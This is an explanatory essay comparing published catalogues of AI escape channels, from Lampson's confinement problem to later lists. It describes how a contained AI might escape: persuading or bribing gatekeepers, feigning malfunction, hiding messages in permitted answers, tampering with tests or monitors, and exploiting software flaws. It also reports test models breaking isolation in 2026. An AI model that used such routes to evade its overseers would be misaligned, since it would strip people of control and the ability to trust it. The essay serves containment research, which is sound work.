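# Published catalogues of AI escape channels and what they achieve

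## What is a catalogue of escape channels, and what is it for?

AI containment means keeping an AI system in an environment where it can affect the outside, or send information there, only as its operators allow. It is also called "boxing" or "confinement". Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), who wrote guidelines for containment software, list all three terms as keywords. An escape channel is any route by which a contained system could act on the outside, or pass information to it, without permission. Since 2012, a small number of researchers have published lists of these channels so that people building containment systems know what to guard.

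Developers usually contain an AI system because they have to test it before they know whether it is safe. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) argues that testing an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, may itself be dangerous if the system is as capable as its testers. Some natural goals would give it a reason to tamper with the test environment, copy itself onto the internet or talk its developers into something risky, so the tests have to happen in a sealed environment. This risk was hypothetical in 2016, but in July 2026 models under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, although the test should have kept them isolated. The security researcher Oli Buckley explains the incident in Loughborough University's *AI models 'escaping' test lab isn't evidence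 of rogue AI*.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The theory is much older than the worry about AI. It starts with Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Suppose a customer wants to run someone else's tax program on his confidential figures. Designers at the time knew how to keep the program out of files he had not opened to it, but he has to give it the figures it needs, and it may pass them on to its owner. He can complain if the program gives a wrong answer, but he will probably never find out if it leaks his figures.

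Lampson wanted a way to constrain any program so that it could not leak information, and he began by listing the leaks he could think of.

| How the data get out | Kind of channel | Lampson's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The program remembers the data and hands them over when its owner next calls it | The program's own memory | Let the program keep nothing from one call to the next |
| It writes them to a permanent file in its owner's directory | Storage | Control by the operating system |
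| It writes them to a temporary file and lets its owner read it | Storage | Control by the operating system |
| It sends a message to another program that its owner runs | Storage | Control by the operating system |
| It encodes them in the bill for its services | Legitimate | Let the customer work out the bill |
| It uses the lock on a shared file as an on-off signal | Storage | Give the reading program a private copy of the file |
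| It varies how heavily it loads the machine | Covert | Make the load follow a pattern that the customer sets |

A storage channel is something the operating system keeps, which the confined program can write and an outsider can read, at once or later. A legitimate channel is an output that the program is there to produce, such as the bill, with the data riding along inside it. Covert channels are those "not intended for information transfer at all". Lampson's example is the load on a shared machine: another program running at the same time can notice the machine slowing down and recovering, and a pattern of slowing and recovering can spell out a message. The effect may be tiny and the signal full of noise. As long as the effect is not zero, though, information theory supplies an encoding that gets the message through reliably, if slowly. (Security engineers have since widened the term, and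 now usually count storage channels as covert too.)

Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would block all these channels, but Lampson rejects this rule as impractical because even asking the operating system to open a file counts as a call. He instead lets a confined program call programs that the customer trusts, and requires any other program it calls to be confined as well. The customer sets whatever goes into the legitimate and covert channels, including the bill. Industrial purchasing already worked this way, where the buyer computes the price from the seller's published terms and the seller can refuse the order. The supervisor, the part of the operating system that runs the other programs, enforces the customer's values, if necessary by slowing the confined program down or generating pointless disk traffic.

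Where enforcement is too burdensome, Lampson allows for tolerating some leakage and capping how much information a covert channel can carry. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that such a cap need not limit the harm from AI agents, because an agent can choose to leak the most damaging fact.

All of these remedies depend on knowing which channels exist. Lampson writes that a supervisor has a surprisingly large but finite number of channels, and that it is necessary to "enumerate them all and then to block each one". He concedes that there is unlikely to be a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. His examples cover the full range of what he could think of, and he takes them as sufficient for the sake of the argument, but he had no way to tell whether the list was complete. Systematic methods of searching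 for covert channels came later.

### From leaking programs to contained AI

In Lampson's scenario, the program works for someone outside who wants the data. A contained AI may be dangerous because of its own behaviour, without any outside accomplice, and the person at the other end of the channel may be one of the people containing it.

The philosopher David Chalmers raised this version of the problem in a 2010 essay on the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machines begin to design machines more intelligent than themselves and intelligence rises steeply. He suggested creating such systems inside simulated worlds, watching how they behave, and giving them access to the real world only if they prove benign. In the ideal case, which he called a leakproof singularity, nothing gets out of the simulation.

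Chalmers thought the ideal "impossible, or at least pointless". A system with no effect on people is of no use to them, and they must at least observe it, which already lets some information out. Observers can also release the system. If it knew of its keepers and could talk to them, it might offer to cure diseases or end poverty, and if it understood human psychology well enough, it could work out what to say to get released. Chalmers therefore added a requirement that Lampson had not needed, that information about people must not leak *in*. He still recommended simulated worlds for early and weaker systems, as imperfect but almost certainly safer than giving them bodies.

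In *Leakproofing the singularity*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2012) joins the two lines of thought. He defines the AI confinement problem as the challenge of restricting an artificially intelligent entity to an environment where it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless whoever is in charge has authorised the exchange. The terms are Lampson's, but "exchange" also covers Chalmers's point about information leaking in.

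Later writers have stayed close to both sources. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) repeats Lampson's rules almost word for word as the minimum for confining an advanced AI. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) defines containment mathematically. A machine is contained if neither its way of computing nor its output encodes or entails a leak of classified information. This definition runs into the difficulty Chalmers raised. If keepers seal a machine in a virtual world, every fact about the real world counts as classified, so the machine cannot help with any real problem.

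Nobody in this literature promises much from confinement. Yampolskiy suggested that his 2012 protocol might delay the harm while people got some benefit from the machine. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a description of the general consensus among researchers that confinement "is impossible to successfully maintain". That consensus is an opinion about very powerful systems that did not yet exist, so it counts for less when the confined system is weaker.

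*The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy's essay for general readers, describes covert channels as ones that the designers of the confinement do not anticipate and that nobody meant for communication. Its example is an AI that signals by controlling a cooling fan. Only the second condition comes from Lampson, whose covert channels stay covert after somebody has written them down. If they also had to be unanticipated, listing a channel would make it no longer covert, and no catalogue could ever contain one. Lampson's definition is therefore the better one for a catalogue.

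Persuasion, the route that Chalmers dwelt on, has a famous demonstration. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, played a confined AI in a private text chat for at least two hours. Another person played the gatekeeper, who could let the AI out but had said that no argument could make him do it. Yudkowsky won the first two games, according to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He later reported three more, of which he won one and lost two. The players had agreed to reveal only the outcome, the transcripts remain unpublished, and Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

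### A list of the ways into a house

The remaining terms are easier to learn from a familiar example. A householder worried about burglars might list the ways in: the front door, the back door, the ground-floor windows, the upstairs windows, the garage, the cellar hatch, the skylight, and a resident who opens the door to a stranger with a convincing story. In the last case, the resident is the gatekeeper and the stranger is using social engineering, which means getting a person to do what the attacker wants through persuasion, deception or pressure.

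This list is a catalogue, a term that covers any published list of escape channels or threats. An alphabetical list is a catalogue but not a taxonomy, which sorts entries into classes by a stated principle. The householder could turn this list into a taxonomy by grouping the entries by what the burglar has to get past, such as a lock, a pane of glass or somebody's judgement.

A class is a kind of route, such as ground-floor windows, and an instance is one case of it, such as a kitchen window left open. The difference matters when someone claims to have fixed something, because shutting the kitchen window doesn't shut the one in the bathroom.

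Coverage is the share of the catalogue's entries against which somebody has built or tested a defence. If the householder has dealt with six of the eight entries, coverage is 75 per cent. A catalogue is complete if it lists every way into this particular house. If the householder deals with the last two entries, coverage rises to 100 per cent, but the cat flap, which was never on the list, is still open. If the house has twelve ways in, the householder has secured two thirds of them. Nobody can work out that figure without knowing about all twelve. The householder could also have reached 100 per cent coverage more easily, by crossing the two undefended entries off the list.

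A careful householder might add a ninth line, "any other way in". This is a residual category, an entry that covers whatever the list does not name. It makes the list complete on paper, but a locksmith cannot fit a lock to it, and it is hard to say what testing it would mean.

The comparison leaves out that information, unlike a burglar, does not need a hole big enough for a person. A covert channel is roughly like a hall light from which people in the street can tell that somebody is home. Nobody installed the light as a signal, and few people would think to include it in a list of their house's weak points.

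### Two claims about catalogues

The argument for catalogues is that they help defenders cover more of the possible escape routes. It goes back to Lampson's instruction to enumerate the channels and block them. A team with a list does not have to rediscover every route, can assign a defence to each entry, and can see which entries are still open. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) takes this approach, modelling the best possible confinement by aggregating all known ideas in the field. He grants that boxing is a poor solution by itself but thinks it is worth having as an additional measure. If the argument is right, people who work from a catalogue should find and close more routes than people who do not, and the systems that do escape should mostly use listed routes that defenders failed to guard.

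The opposing claim is that a catalogue misleads its users because it looks complete. Readers of a long, tidy list may assume that it includes every channel and stop looking for others. Yudkowsky gave a related reason for keeping his AI-box games secret. If the gatekeepers' reasons for letting him out had become public, sceptics could have said that they would never have fallen for that argument, and gone on believing that no other would work on them either. When people asked how he had won, he replied, "Learn to respect the unknown unknowns."

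An omission alone does not establish this second claim, since every list made by people leaves something out. The list's users would also have to search less widely than they would without it, or be more confident in their defences than is justified. Both claims can be true, because a list could help a team with the routes on it while making the team less attentive to others. The net effect would then depend on how much the list omits and which routes escaping systems take.

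## Which escape channels do the published catalogues list?

Yampolskiy's 2012 paper, which defined the AI confinement problem, also listed ways out of confinement. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* gives five classes from that list:

- System resource attacks. The AI uses the hardware it runs on to signal to the outside, even if its keepers have physically isolated the machine.
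- Social engineering attacks. The AI studies a guard's background, beliefs, biases and state of mind, then tries deception, friendship, blackmail or bribery. It might offer to cure a guard's sick relative in exchange for its freedom.
- Attacks beyond current physics. The AI discovers physical laws that people do not know and uses them to send messages or get out.
- External causes of escape. A war, a terrorist attack or a group of robot-rights activists sets the AI free.
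- Information leaking in. The AI learns about human weaknesses and the limits of current technology, and uses this knowledge to prepare an escape.

The survey's latest revision cites a report from 2026, so the list is still in circulation after fourteen years. According to *AI boxing is news somehow*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, Yampolskiy's paper also has a section on "Pseudoscientific attacks", which deals with psychic powers, so the original list has at least six classes. The survey lists its five only as examples, but someone who knew only the survey could not tell that a class was missing.

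Armstrong (2013) starts from an oracle AI, a confined system that has no physical manipulators and can only answer questions in text. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, he warns that such a system could persuade people to give it power, hide messages in its answers, hand over technology with a trap built into it, or become so important to the economy that nobody dares to switch it off. The chapter is a short companion to *Thinking Inside the Box*, in which Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discuss control methods at greater length. *Security solutions for intelligent and complex systems*, by Armstrong and Yampolskiy, also lists traps, social engineering and dependence as the dangers of an oracle.

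Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, derive the escape routes from the AI's abilities. Their earlier paper, *The AGI Containment Problem*, is a less detailed version of the same guidelines. They take six "cognitive superpowers" from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*: intelligence amplification, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economically productive work. A system that is good at planning and hacking could get out through security flaws. If it is also good at technology, it might find side channels, which are signals in the physical by-products of computing, such as power use. Skill at social manipulation would let it use social engineering. The remaining abilities would give it something to bargain with, so it could make tempting offers or serious threats.

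In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), Barrett and Baum treat escape as one event in a larger model of risk, which links decisions people could make to the events those decisions would influence. In the model, two kinds of containment, "AI confinement" and "AI enforcement", influence whether a superintelligence gets out. It might escape by persuading or tricking a gatekeeper, by pretending to malfunction so that its keepers temporarily disable the containment, or by interacting with the outside in a way the designers didn't anticipate.

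Turchin's 2021 paper on confinement lists more than fifty defences instead of attacks. A defence usually implies an escape route. For example, a rule against network access implies an escape over the network. However, a list of defences leaves out any route that has no defence.

### People who can let the AI out

All four lists of attacks include social engineering, which Armstrong considers an oracle's most dangerous tool. He argues that because software can be copied, developers could train copies of a system in different skills and network them into a committee. The committee would share information faster than any human organisation and might think a thousand times faster than its keepers. A gatekeeper would in effect be arguing with that committee. Good intentions would not protect the gatekeeper from offers of the kind Chalmers imagined, such as an end to poverty, and the committee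 could also exploit rivalries among the keepers and weaknesses in their institutions.

Armstrong's evidence for persuasion as an escape channel is Yudkowsky's AI-box games. They suggest that a gatekeeper's firm intention to refuse is not enough, and a real AI might have more to offer the gatekeeper than a person playing the AI. But five private games cannot show how often persuasion would work.

Babcock and colleagues separate offers and threats from manipulation, whereas Yampolskiy's list puts bribery and blackmail under social engineering. The distinction matters for defence because training might help a guard recognise manipulation, but it would do much less against a genuine offer, such as a cure for a disease from a system that can produce one.

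The feigned malfunction in Barrett and Baum's model differs from the preceding channels because the keepers think they are repairing a fault and never decide to release anything. A gatekeeper who has sworn never to let the AI out could keep that promise and still open the box. Babcock and colleagues point out that the AI-box games concern people who let the AI out deliberately, and that nobody had explored how a system might get people to open a container by accident. A feigned malfunction is one way to do so.

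An AI could also escape through people other than its official gatekeepers. Babcock and colleagues worry that a system could get messages to distant third parties, or to non-experts near the machine who do not understand that a harmless-looking action, such as plugging something in, can matter. They see one advantage over ordinary corporate security, which has to protect a large company full of untrained staff. Only a few people need to deal with the AI directly, so a laboratory can screen and train them carefully, although they would still face whatever trickery the system is capable of.

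Some releases require nothing from the AI. Babcock and colleagues write that an employee might let it out for ideological reasons, and that a laboratory with a working prototype would probably attract spies. Yampolskiy's external causes are similar. Babcock and colleagues discuss the employee and the spies under human factors, six sections after the routes they derive from the AI's abilities, because these risks depend on people's motives. A team that worked only from the derived routes would therefore miss two risks that the same paper describes.

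### Software, hardware and walls

The catalogues disagree most sharply about the physical box. Armstrong is confident that it can be made secure. His oracle might sit inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, filled with inert gas and buried in a concrete bunker. It would have little or no control over anything with moving parts, because access to a manufacturing base would give it many ways to escape physically. He trusts simple precautions more than clever ones, since a machine might hack an advanced electronic lock but could not break through a wall without limbs. He writes that if the physical box is well designed, social engineering is the only way out. He adds that people probably already know how to build such restrictions, so further research on them would bring only minor gains.

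Four years later, Babcock and colleagues wrote that "essentially no work" had gone into preventing an AGI from tampering with data and hacking its way to the internet. They searched a public database of known software flaws for entries on common sandboxing and virtualisation products, which run a program without giving it access to the rest of the computer. In every major product they looked at, somebody had found a critical vulnerability within the previous two years, and the rate of new discoveries suggested many more to come.

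The catalogues include channels that remain open even when the machine is disconnected from the internet. The AI could still falsify its test results, interfere with the systems that monitor it, or modify its hardware so that some part of it persists. This kind of tampering is easy to overlook in a list of escape routes, but it matters because developers might themselves release an AI that had falsified its safety tests.

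The two positions concern different machines, so they conflict less than they seem to. Armstrong's oracle only answers questions. Babcock and colleagues consider a system that researchers are still developing, on many linked computers with graphics processors. The drivers for those processors are complicated programs that need low-level access to the hardware, which makes them hard to secure. Armstrong may be right about a bunker in which nobody has to do research. But developers test their models in working computer environments, as OpenAI was doing in July 2026 when its models broke into Hugging Face, and the analysis by Babcock and colleagues is more useful for that purpose.

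They recommend combining different kinds of defences. They sort the tools into five categories: physical isolation, restrictions built into a programming language, restrictions that the operating system imposes on a running program, virtual machines, and emulation of the computer instruction by instruction. Tools in the same category tend to share strengths and limitations, so adding a tool from another category helps more than adding one of the same kind. Each layer should also hide the next, so that the AI cannot probe an outer layer until it has broken through those inside it.

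They would put tripwires between the layers to detect suspicious activity and shut the system down. A technical tripwire monitors how the program runs and might detect that it has modified itself. A semantic tripwire would check for a plan to deceive the developers, but nobody could design one in detail without knowing how the AI's algorithms represent plans. The effectiveness of both kinds depends on how people respond to them. Developers may ignore an alarm or turn it off if they decide it keeps going off for no reason.

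Yampolskiy's list, as *AI Safety Landscape* reports it, has five headings, including one that covers undiscovered laws of physics, but no separate one for software flaws. The survey includes the possibility that an AI might find and exploit vulnerabilities, both in its general discussion and under the heading on information leaking in, but it describes system resource attacks as signalling through hardware.

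Signalling through hardware comes directly from Lampson's covert channels, and Yampolskiy includes it, as do Babcock and colleagues. But a contained AI with no outside accomplice can use such a signal only if it reaches a person or machine that can act on it. Babcock and colleagues therefore discuss the channel under human factors, as a way to get messages to researchers or strangers.

They are less concerned about exotic physics. They mention futurists who have imagined computations that trigger unknown corner cases in physics, or log files that hack the brains of people who read them, but they consider software vulnerabilities more pressing. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, who work at RAND, an American research institute, argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* that a superintelligence would still have to operate within the constraints of computation, information theory and physics.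 This is a good answer to anyone who treats such a machine as almost omnipotent. It does not rule out Yampolskiy's class, however, because a machine that exploited undiscovered physical laws would still be obeying physics. In practice, a defender has nothing to build or test against this class.

### Answers that go out and questions that come in

Armstrong would restrict an oracle's output to as few as three answers: yes, no and undetermined. The oracle would then need much longer to mount a social engineering attack. He also considers letting it give a probability to three significant figures, which would be more informative and more dangerous.

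A choice among three answers carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits of information, while a choice among a thousand numbers carries at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. An oracle that used every answer to smuggle out a 1,000-bit message, enough for a sentence or two, would need about 630 answers in the first case and 100 in the second. Armstrong notes that fuller answers partly offset this difference because they leave people with fewer follow-up questions to ask.

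Yampolskiy wanted to restrict communication as well. His protocol, as *AI Safety Landscape* describes it, has several security levels, and the higher ones limit input and output more tightly. The keepers begin at a high level. Once that level has proved safe for a set time, they reset the system to its initial state and move down one level, repeating this until they reach the level of communication they want. He also required that all supervision and maintenance go through unintelligent programs that have no option to release the AI. This removes the person who might give in to persuasion, but *AI boxing is news somehow* objects that an AI could game an unintelligent program too. The objection is fair, because the software may have flaws that give the AI another way out.

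Neither proposal addresses harm from the content of an answer that looks honest. Armstrong concedes that even a tightly restricted oracle could push human development in a direction it prefers, or supply a brilliant piece of technology with an undetectable flaw. As one check, he suggests picking answers at random after the oracle has given them and testing those exhaustively. Testing, say, a thousand answers would give people a good estimate of how far to trust the rest. The selection has to come afterwards because an oracle that could tell which questions were tests might answer them differently. The method also assumes that people could solve all the questions themselves, given enough time, but they would most want a superintelligence for questions they could not solve.

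Another check is to put the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate with each other. A lie would succeed only if all of them told the same lie, which is unlikely if their designs and motivations differ enough.

Armstrong's last danger, dependence, is hardly an escape, because nothing crosses the boundary without permission. People keep using the oracle, with everyone's approval, until they rely on it too heavily to stop, and by then the box no longer gives them control over it. His list covers the ways an oracle could be dangerous while it stays in its box, so it includes entries that a list of escape routes would leave out.

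Every question also gives the AI information. Armstrong explains the difficulty using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. No general method can compute it, but a superintelligence could approximate it better than people can, and so could find structure in a question that its writer didn't know was there. The AI's keepers would therefore be making "errors we couldn't even know we had committed".

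Researchers disagree about how much a system could learn from a few questions. Babcock and colleagues report that Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligent mind might learn much about how the world works from very little data. Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, has argued that acquiring knowledge takes a lot of gradual observation. The theory available in 2017 was not enough to settle the question, and Babcock and colleagues accept that intuition may be a poor guide to what a system can learn from a body of text.

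Babcock and colleagues would withhold detailed information about its containment from the contained system, which would include a catalogue of escape channels. They would also withhold books on psychology, negotiation and cybersecurity. But this policy conflicts with another aim of safety research, which is to teach AI systems what people value. To learn this, a system needs information about human preferences, which would also help it manipulate people. They expect value learning to take priority and weaken any defence that relies on keeping the AI ignorant, so they call for stronger measures of other kinds.

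### How capable the lists assume the AI to be

Whether a route belongs on a list depends on what the AI can do. Babcock and colleagues observe that earlier work generally assumed the contained system was superintelligent. On that assumption, the system could use any exploit that seems theoretically possible, and containment is acceptable only if there are strong theoretical reasons to think nothing could circumvent it. This explains why the 2012 list could include unknown physics and psychic powers.

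Babcock and colleagues think that researchers would refuse to work under such conditions, and they distinguish three grades of containment. Heavy containment is for a superintelligence, and might limit it to a handful of yes-or-no answers in a securely shuffled order. Medium containment adds only a modest burden, for example by preventing the AI from accumulating information about its developers between runs. Light containment uses convenient tools such as firewalls and sandboxes. It would probably not hold a superintelligence, but it could hold a weaker system and protect a team that has made a breakthrough without noticing.

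*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) grades systems by "escape potential" instead of listing escape routes. Conventional software is at level 0 and needs only the usual cybersecurity. At level 1, a system may find unexpected behaviour that technically achieves its goal but that nobody wanted, as happens with genetic algorithms, which improve candidate solutions by varying and selecting them. The risk of a hostile escape is low at levels 1 and 2. A level 3 system, such as an AGI, has both the ability and the drive to break through most security. Confining it indefinitely is impossible, but people could still get limited benefit from it if they had robust defences in software, in hardware and against social engineering.

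A scale like this names no routes, so it cannot omit one, but it can still put a system at the wrong level. According to the guide, the AI of its day either made no attempt to escape or was unable to break out of simulations. Some systems had got through one layer of confinement, but none had endangered people or shown that it could establish itself on remote computers. The events of July 2026 made that assessment out of date. They also show a limit of the scale, since a team that learns its system has moved up a level still has to find out which routes to close.

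Turchin's assumptions are closer to those of Babcock and colleagues. He argues that his measures would work only to prevent the creation of a superintelligence, not to contain one that already existed. His model is the nuclear power station, where operators keep the chain reaction below a safe threshold. An AI might similarly be useful while still too weak to hack its containment from the inside. His four levels of defence also follow the pattern of a power station: safety built into the design, active monitoring, barriers to escape, and remote measures to limit the damage if the barriers fail.

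### The lists side by side

The table compares the four lists of attacks. "In passing" means the author mentions a route without making it an entry, and a dash means the list does not name it.

| Class of escape channel or danger | Yampolskiy | Armstrong | Babcock and colleagues | Barrett and Baum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering of the keepers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feigned malfunction | – | – | – | Yes |
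| Messages to people outside the team | – | – | Yes | – |
| Release by insiders or outside forces | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Flaws in software | – | In passing | Yes | – |
| Signals through hardware | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Messages hidden in permitted output | In passing | Yes | Yes | – |
| Tampering with tests or monitoring | – | In passing | Yes | – |
| Physical escape by manufacturing | – | Yes | – | – |
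| Technology with a hidden trap | – | Yes | – | – |
| Human dependence on the system | – | Yes | – | – |
| Undiscovered physics | Yes | – | In passing | – |
| Psychic powers | Yes | – | – | – |
| Information leaking in | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Methods that nobody anticipated | – | In passing | In passing | Yes |

Social engineering is the only class on all four lists, so a defender who read any one of them would learn to worry about persuasion. The agreement is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be, because Armstrong and Babcock et al. both rely on Yudkowsky's games, and Yampolskiy is an author of two of the lists.

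Information leaking in is the next most common class, appearing on three lists. Six of the fifteen classes appear on only one list: feigned malfunction, messages to people outside the team, escape by manufacturing, trapped technology, dependence, and psychic powers. Most people would leave out psychic powers. The other five are reasonable concerns, and a defender would have to read three papers to find them all.

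The dashes in the last column deserve less weight than the others, because Barrett and Baum were modelling a catastrophe and used their three routes to illustrate how one event in it could happen. Babcock and colleagues give the longest list, in a paper entirely about containment, but it still lacks trapped technology and dependence. Both dangers come from people using what the AI gives them, whereas Babcock and colleagues were designing a test environment in which people study the AI's output before anyone relies on it.

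### What the authors expect to have missed

None of these writers claims that a list is complete, though they allow for omissions in different ways. Armstrong asks readers to imagine themselves in the oracle's place. He writes that most people can think of three or four plausible ways out, and that the oracle would think of those "and better ones". Because a superintelligence is assumed to be more inventive than people, his list is a lower limit on what it could come up with.

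Babcock and colleagues set themselves the highest standard of completeness. They divide containment into seven subproblems: modelling the threat, trading security against usability, concrete mechanisms, managing sensitive information, human factors, tripwires, and graceful degradation (keeping the system secure when one part fails). They cover all seven instead of concentrating on one because their priority was "not to have any blind spots". One of their criteria for success is finding, as far as possible, all the likely attack surfaces. Later, after naming two hard-to-control ways an AI might convey messages, they add that "presumably other modes also exist that we're not yet aware of".

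These two passages are compatible. The first is an aim for which subjects containment research should cover, and the second is an admission about the routes within one of those subjects. A team can assign someone to all seven subproblems and still not know every way a machine can send a message. The breadth of a framework is therefore little evidence that the lists inside it are complete.

Babcock and colleagues also base their caution on a saying in computer security that anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break. They conclude that good security comes only with time and careful review by many independent experts. They would accept a design that needs a few simple bug fixes at first, provided that such a review could eventually justify confidence in it. By the same reasoning, the people who wrote a catalogue are badly placed to judge whether it is complete, because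 they are likely to overlook the same routes when they check it as when they wrote it.

Yampolskiy and Turchin both doubt confinement as a whole. Yampolskiy hopes only to give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution. Turchin thinks failure is inevitable in the end. He concludes that if every use of a powerful AI carries some chance of escape, its keepers should decide in advance to use it only a limited number of times. They can follow this advice without knowing which route the AI would take.

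Only Barrett and Baum include an entry for escape methods that the designers failed to anticipate. This entry is little help in building defences, but it is useful in a risk model. An estimate of the probability that an AI escapes will be too low if it leaves out the routes nobody has thought of.

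## How were the lists made, and do they work as classifications?

Because there were almost no escapes to study, the containment lists were based on what their compilers expected a very capable machine to want and be able to do. Armstrong imagined himself in the oracle's place. Babcock and colleagues more formally wrote a threat model, which describes an attacker's aims and abilities. They based the aims on the thesis that an AI with almost any goal will also come to protect itself, copy itself and acquire resources. They argue that even if this thesis is false, it may still serve as an upper limit on the difficulty of the problem, since it is hard to think of anything more dangerous than a superintelligence bent on world domination.

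Assuming the worst about a machine's motives is cautious, but it doesn't identify the routes the machine could take. Babcock and colleagues derived the routes from Bostrom's six abilities, so they will miss any route that depends on an ability Bostrom left out. They call their threat model preliminary and write that a more comprehensive one would require reviewing research on AI safety and forecasting.

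Other entries came from computer security. The idea of signals through hardware goes back to Lampson. The entry on software flaws has unusually good support, because Babcock and colleagues searched a database and found real flaws in products that a laboratory might use as a container. Even this evidence applies only loosely to AI containment, since they point out that nobody had developed the existing sandboxing tools with a contained AI in mind.

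The evidence for persuasion as an escape channel comes from role-play. Babcock and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's AI-box games and a replication as "informal studies" that provide data about the strategies an AI would use on the people confining it. Yudkowsky's transcripts are unpublished, so any such data must come mostly from the replication.

### One list, from 2012 to the survey

*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models*, a long survey by six researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, repeats the classes that Yampolskiy published in 2012. The researchers found their sources by searching scholarly databases for set combinations of keywords, then following the references and citations of key papers. Two of them independently screened the titles and abstracts and settled disagreements by discussion. The survey includes papers with a substantive technical contribution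 and excludes short position pieces.

This method selects papers carefully but includes no step for testing their claims. The survey lists the five escape classes together in a passage on confinement, as examples of "potential escape paths", with a single citation to Yampolskiy. It adds no classes and reports no test of any of the five. It illustrates them with imagined cases, such as a terrorist who breaks in and frees the AI to cause havoc, or an AI that uses parallel universes.

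The next paragraph of the survey recommends the 2017 guidelines by Babcock and colleagues to anyone building a containment environment. Those guidelines are a later and longer treatment of escape routes, but the survey does not merge them into its list. The list still omits messages to people outside the team, for example.

The only experiment in the passage is Yudkowsky's, and the survey makes its evidence look stronger than he did. According to the survey, critics fear that an AI could exploit weaknesses in its confinement to communicate with the outside, and Yudkowsky ran his experiment "to validate this concern" and was "often able to convince the gatekeepers". He reported winning three of five games and called the results anecdotal. The games tested only persuasion, so they could not validate a fear about any other kind of weakness.

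The classification also got worse as it was passed on. The survey introduces the five classes as escape paths "in addition to human factors", but one is social engineering, and another, information leaking in, is partly about an AI learning people's weaknesses.

The classes may still be right, but when the same class appears in both the 2012 paper and the revised survey, it comes from one person's reasoning both times, so the survey does not confirm the paper.

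### What security research asks of a taxonomy

Computer security had a similar problem earlier. Howard (1998), in *Security Incidents on the Internet*, writes that knowledge of incidents was limited and mainly anecdotal before his research. He developed a taxonomy and used it to classify 4,299 incidents reported between 1989 and 1995 to the CERT Coordination Center, which helps internet users respond to attacks.

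His later report with Thomas Longstaff includes criteria for judging such a scheme. CTOvision's *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, a review of that report on a technology website, gives these among them:

- The categories are mutually exclusive, so that putting a case in one rules out all the others.
- They are exhaustive, so that together they include every possibility.
- They are unambiguous, meaning clear and precise enough to leave no doubt about where a case belongs.

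The last criterion implies a simple test. If two people sort the same cases separately, they should get the same result.

Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, take biology as their model. A biologist can give every species a unique place by naming its kingdom, phylum, class, order, family and genus, and two animals of the same kind always fall into the same groups. Bishop and Bailey want the same for security flaws, partly because giving each flaw one place would let analysts count the known flaws in each class and decide where to concentrate their efforts to remove them.

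They then examined three existing schemes, two of them from projects of the 1970s, and showed that two security flaws could each fit several categories under all three. So other security classifications also have trouble meeting the standard applied to the containment lists. Stating the sorting rules should help, because readers can then see why an item was put in a category and can object. Aslam, Krsul and Spafford (1996), for example, published the criteria they used to categorise faults in the Unix operating system, along with examples of each type.

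Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) take a less strict view in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*. They write that a taxonomy "implicitly embodies a theory" of the things in it, so it is never neutral. Whoever designs one decides which facts to record and which differences matter, and should therefore start from the questions it has to help answer. Their three questions were how a flaw got into a system, when it got in, and where in the system it is. They classified each of 50 documented flaws separately under all three.

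The answers lead to different defences. If most flaws are accidents, for example, a company should spend more on reviewing and testing its code. If malicious programmers planted most of them, it may do better to hire more trustworthy people.

Landwehr and colleagues made their categories exclusive and exhaustive where they could, but found this was often infeasible, especially at the finer levels. They gave two of the 50 flaws a secondary category, and several of their categories are called "other". They insisted on real examples because "an unpopulated taxonomy teaches us little".

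### The containment lists under these tests

The classes on Yampolskiy's list overlap because they are based on different criteria. System resource attacks and social engineering are means of escape. External causes are defined by who starts the escape, and attacks beyond current physics by the limits of human knowledge. Information leaking in is preparation for an escape by another route. A robot-rights activist whom the AI has talked into freeing it would belong under both social engineering and external causes. Landwehr and colleagues avoided this kind of overlap by applying each of their criteria separately. A containment list could do the same, for instance by recording who started an escape, what it passed through and which safeguard failed.

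Babcock and colleagues classify by a single principle, the AI's abilities, but their classes overlap too. They note that abilities can combine. A system that can make compelling offers or threats, for example, could use them to assist its manipulation. One escape might need planning, hacking and social skill at once. The overlap is even clearer in Barrett and Baum's risk model, where they mention tricking a gatekeeper and pretending to malfunction as separate routes, although pretending to malfunction is a way of tricking the gatekeeper.

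Barrett and Baum's list is not exhaustive, even with its entry for unanticipated escapes, because a software flaw that the designers knew about but never repaired would fit none of its three routes. This omission is reasonable in a model that only needed illustrations, but it would be serious in a checklist.

Neither Babcock and colleagues nor the survey reports having two people sort the same escapes independently, although the survey did use two independent judges to choose papers. Some disagreements are predictable without such a test. For example, someone who had already thought of signalling with a cooling fan would count the fan as a covert channel under Lampson's definition, but not under the one in Yampolskiy's essay, which covers only channels that the designers did not anticipate.

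Even a careful classification can fail to fit its own examples. In their chart, Landwehr and colleagues put covert channels among the flaws that people introduce intentionally but without malice, yet they also describe a covert channel that probably got into a system inadvertently.

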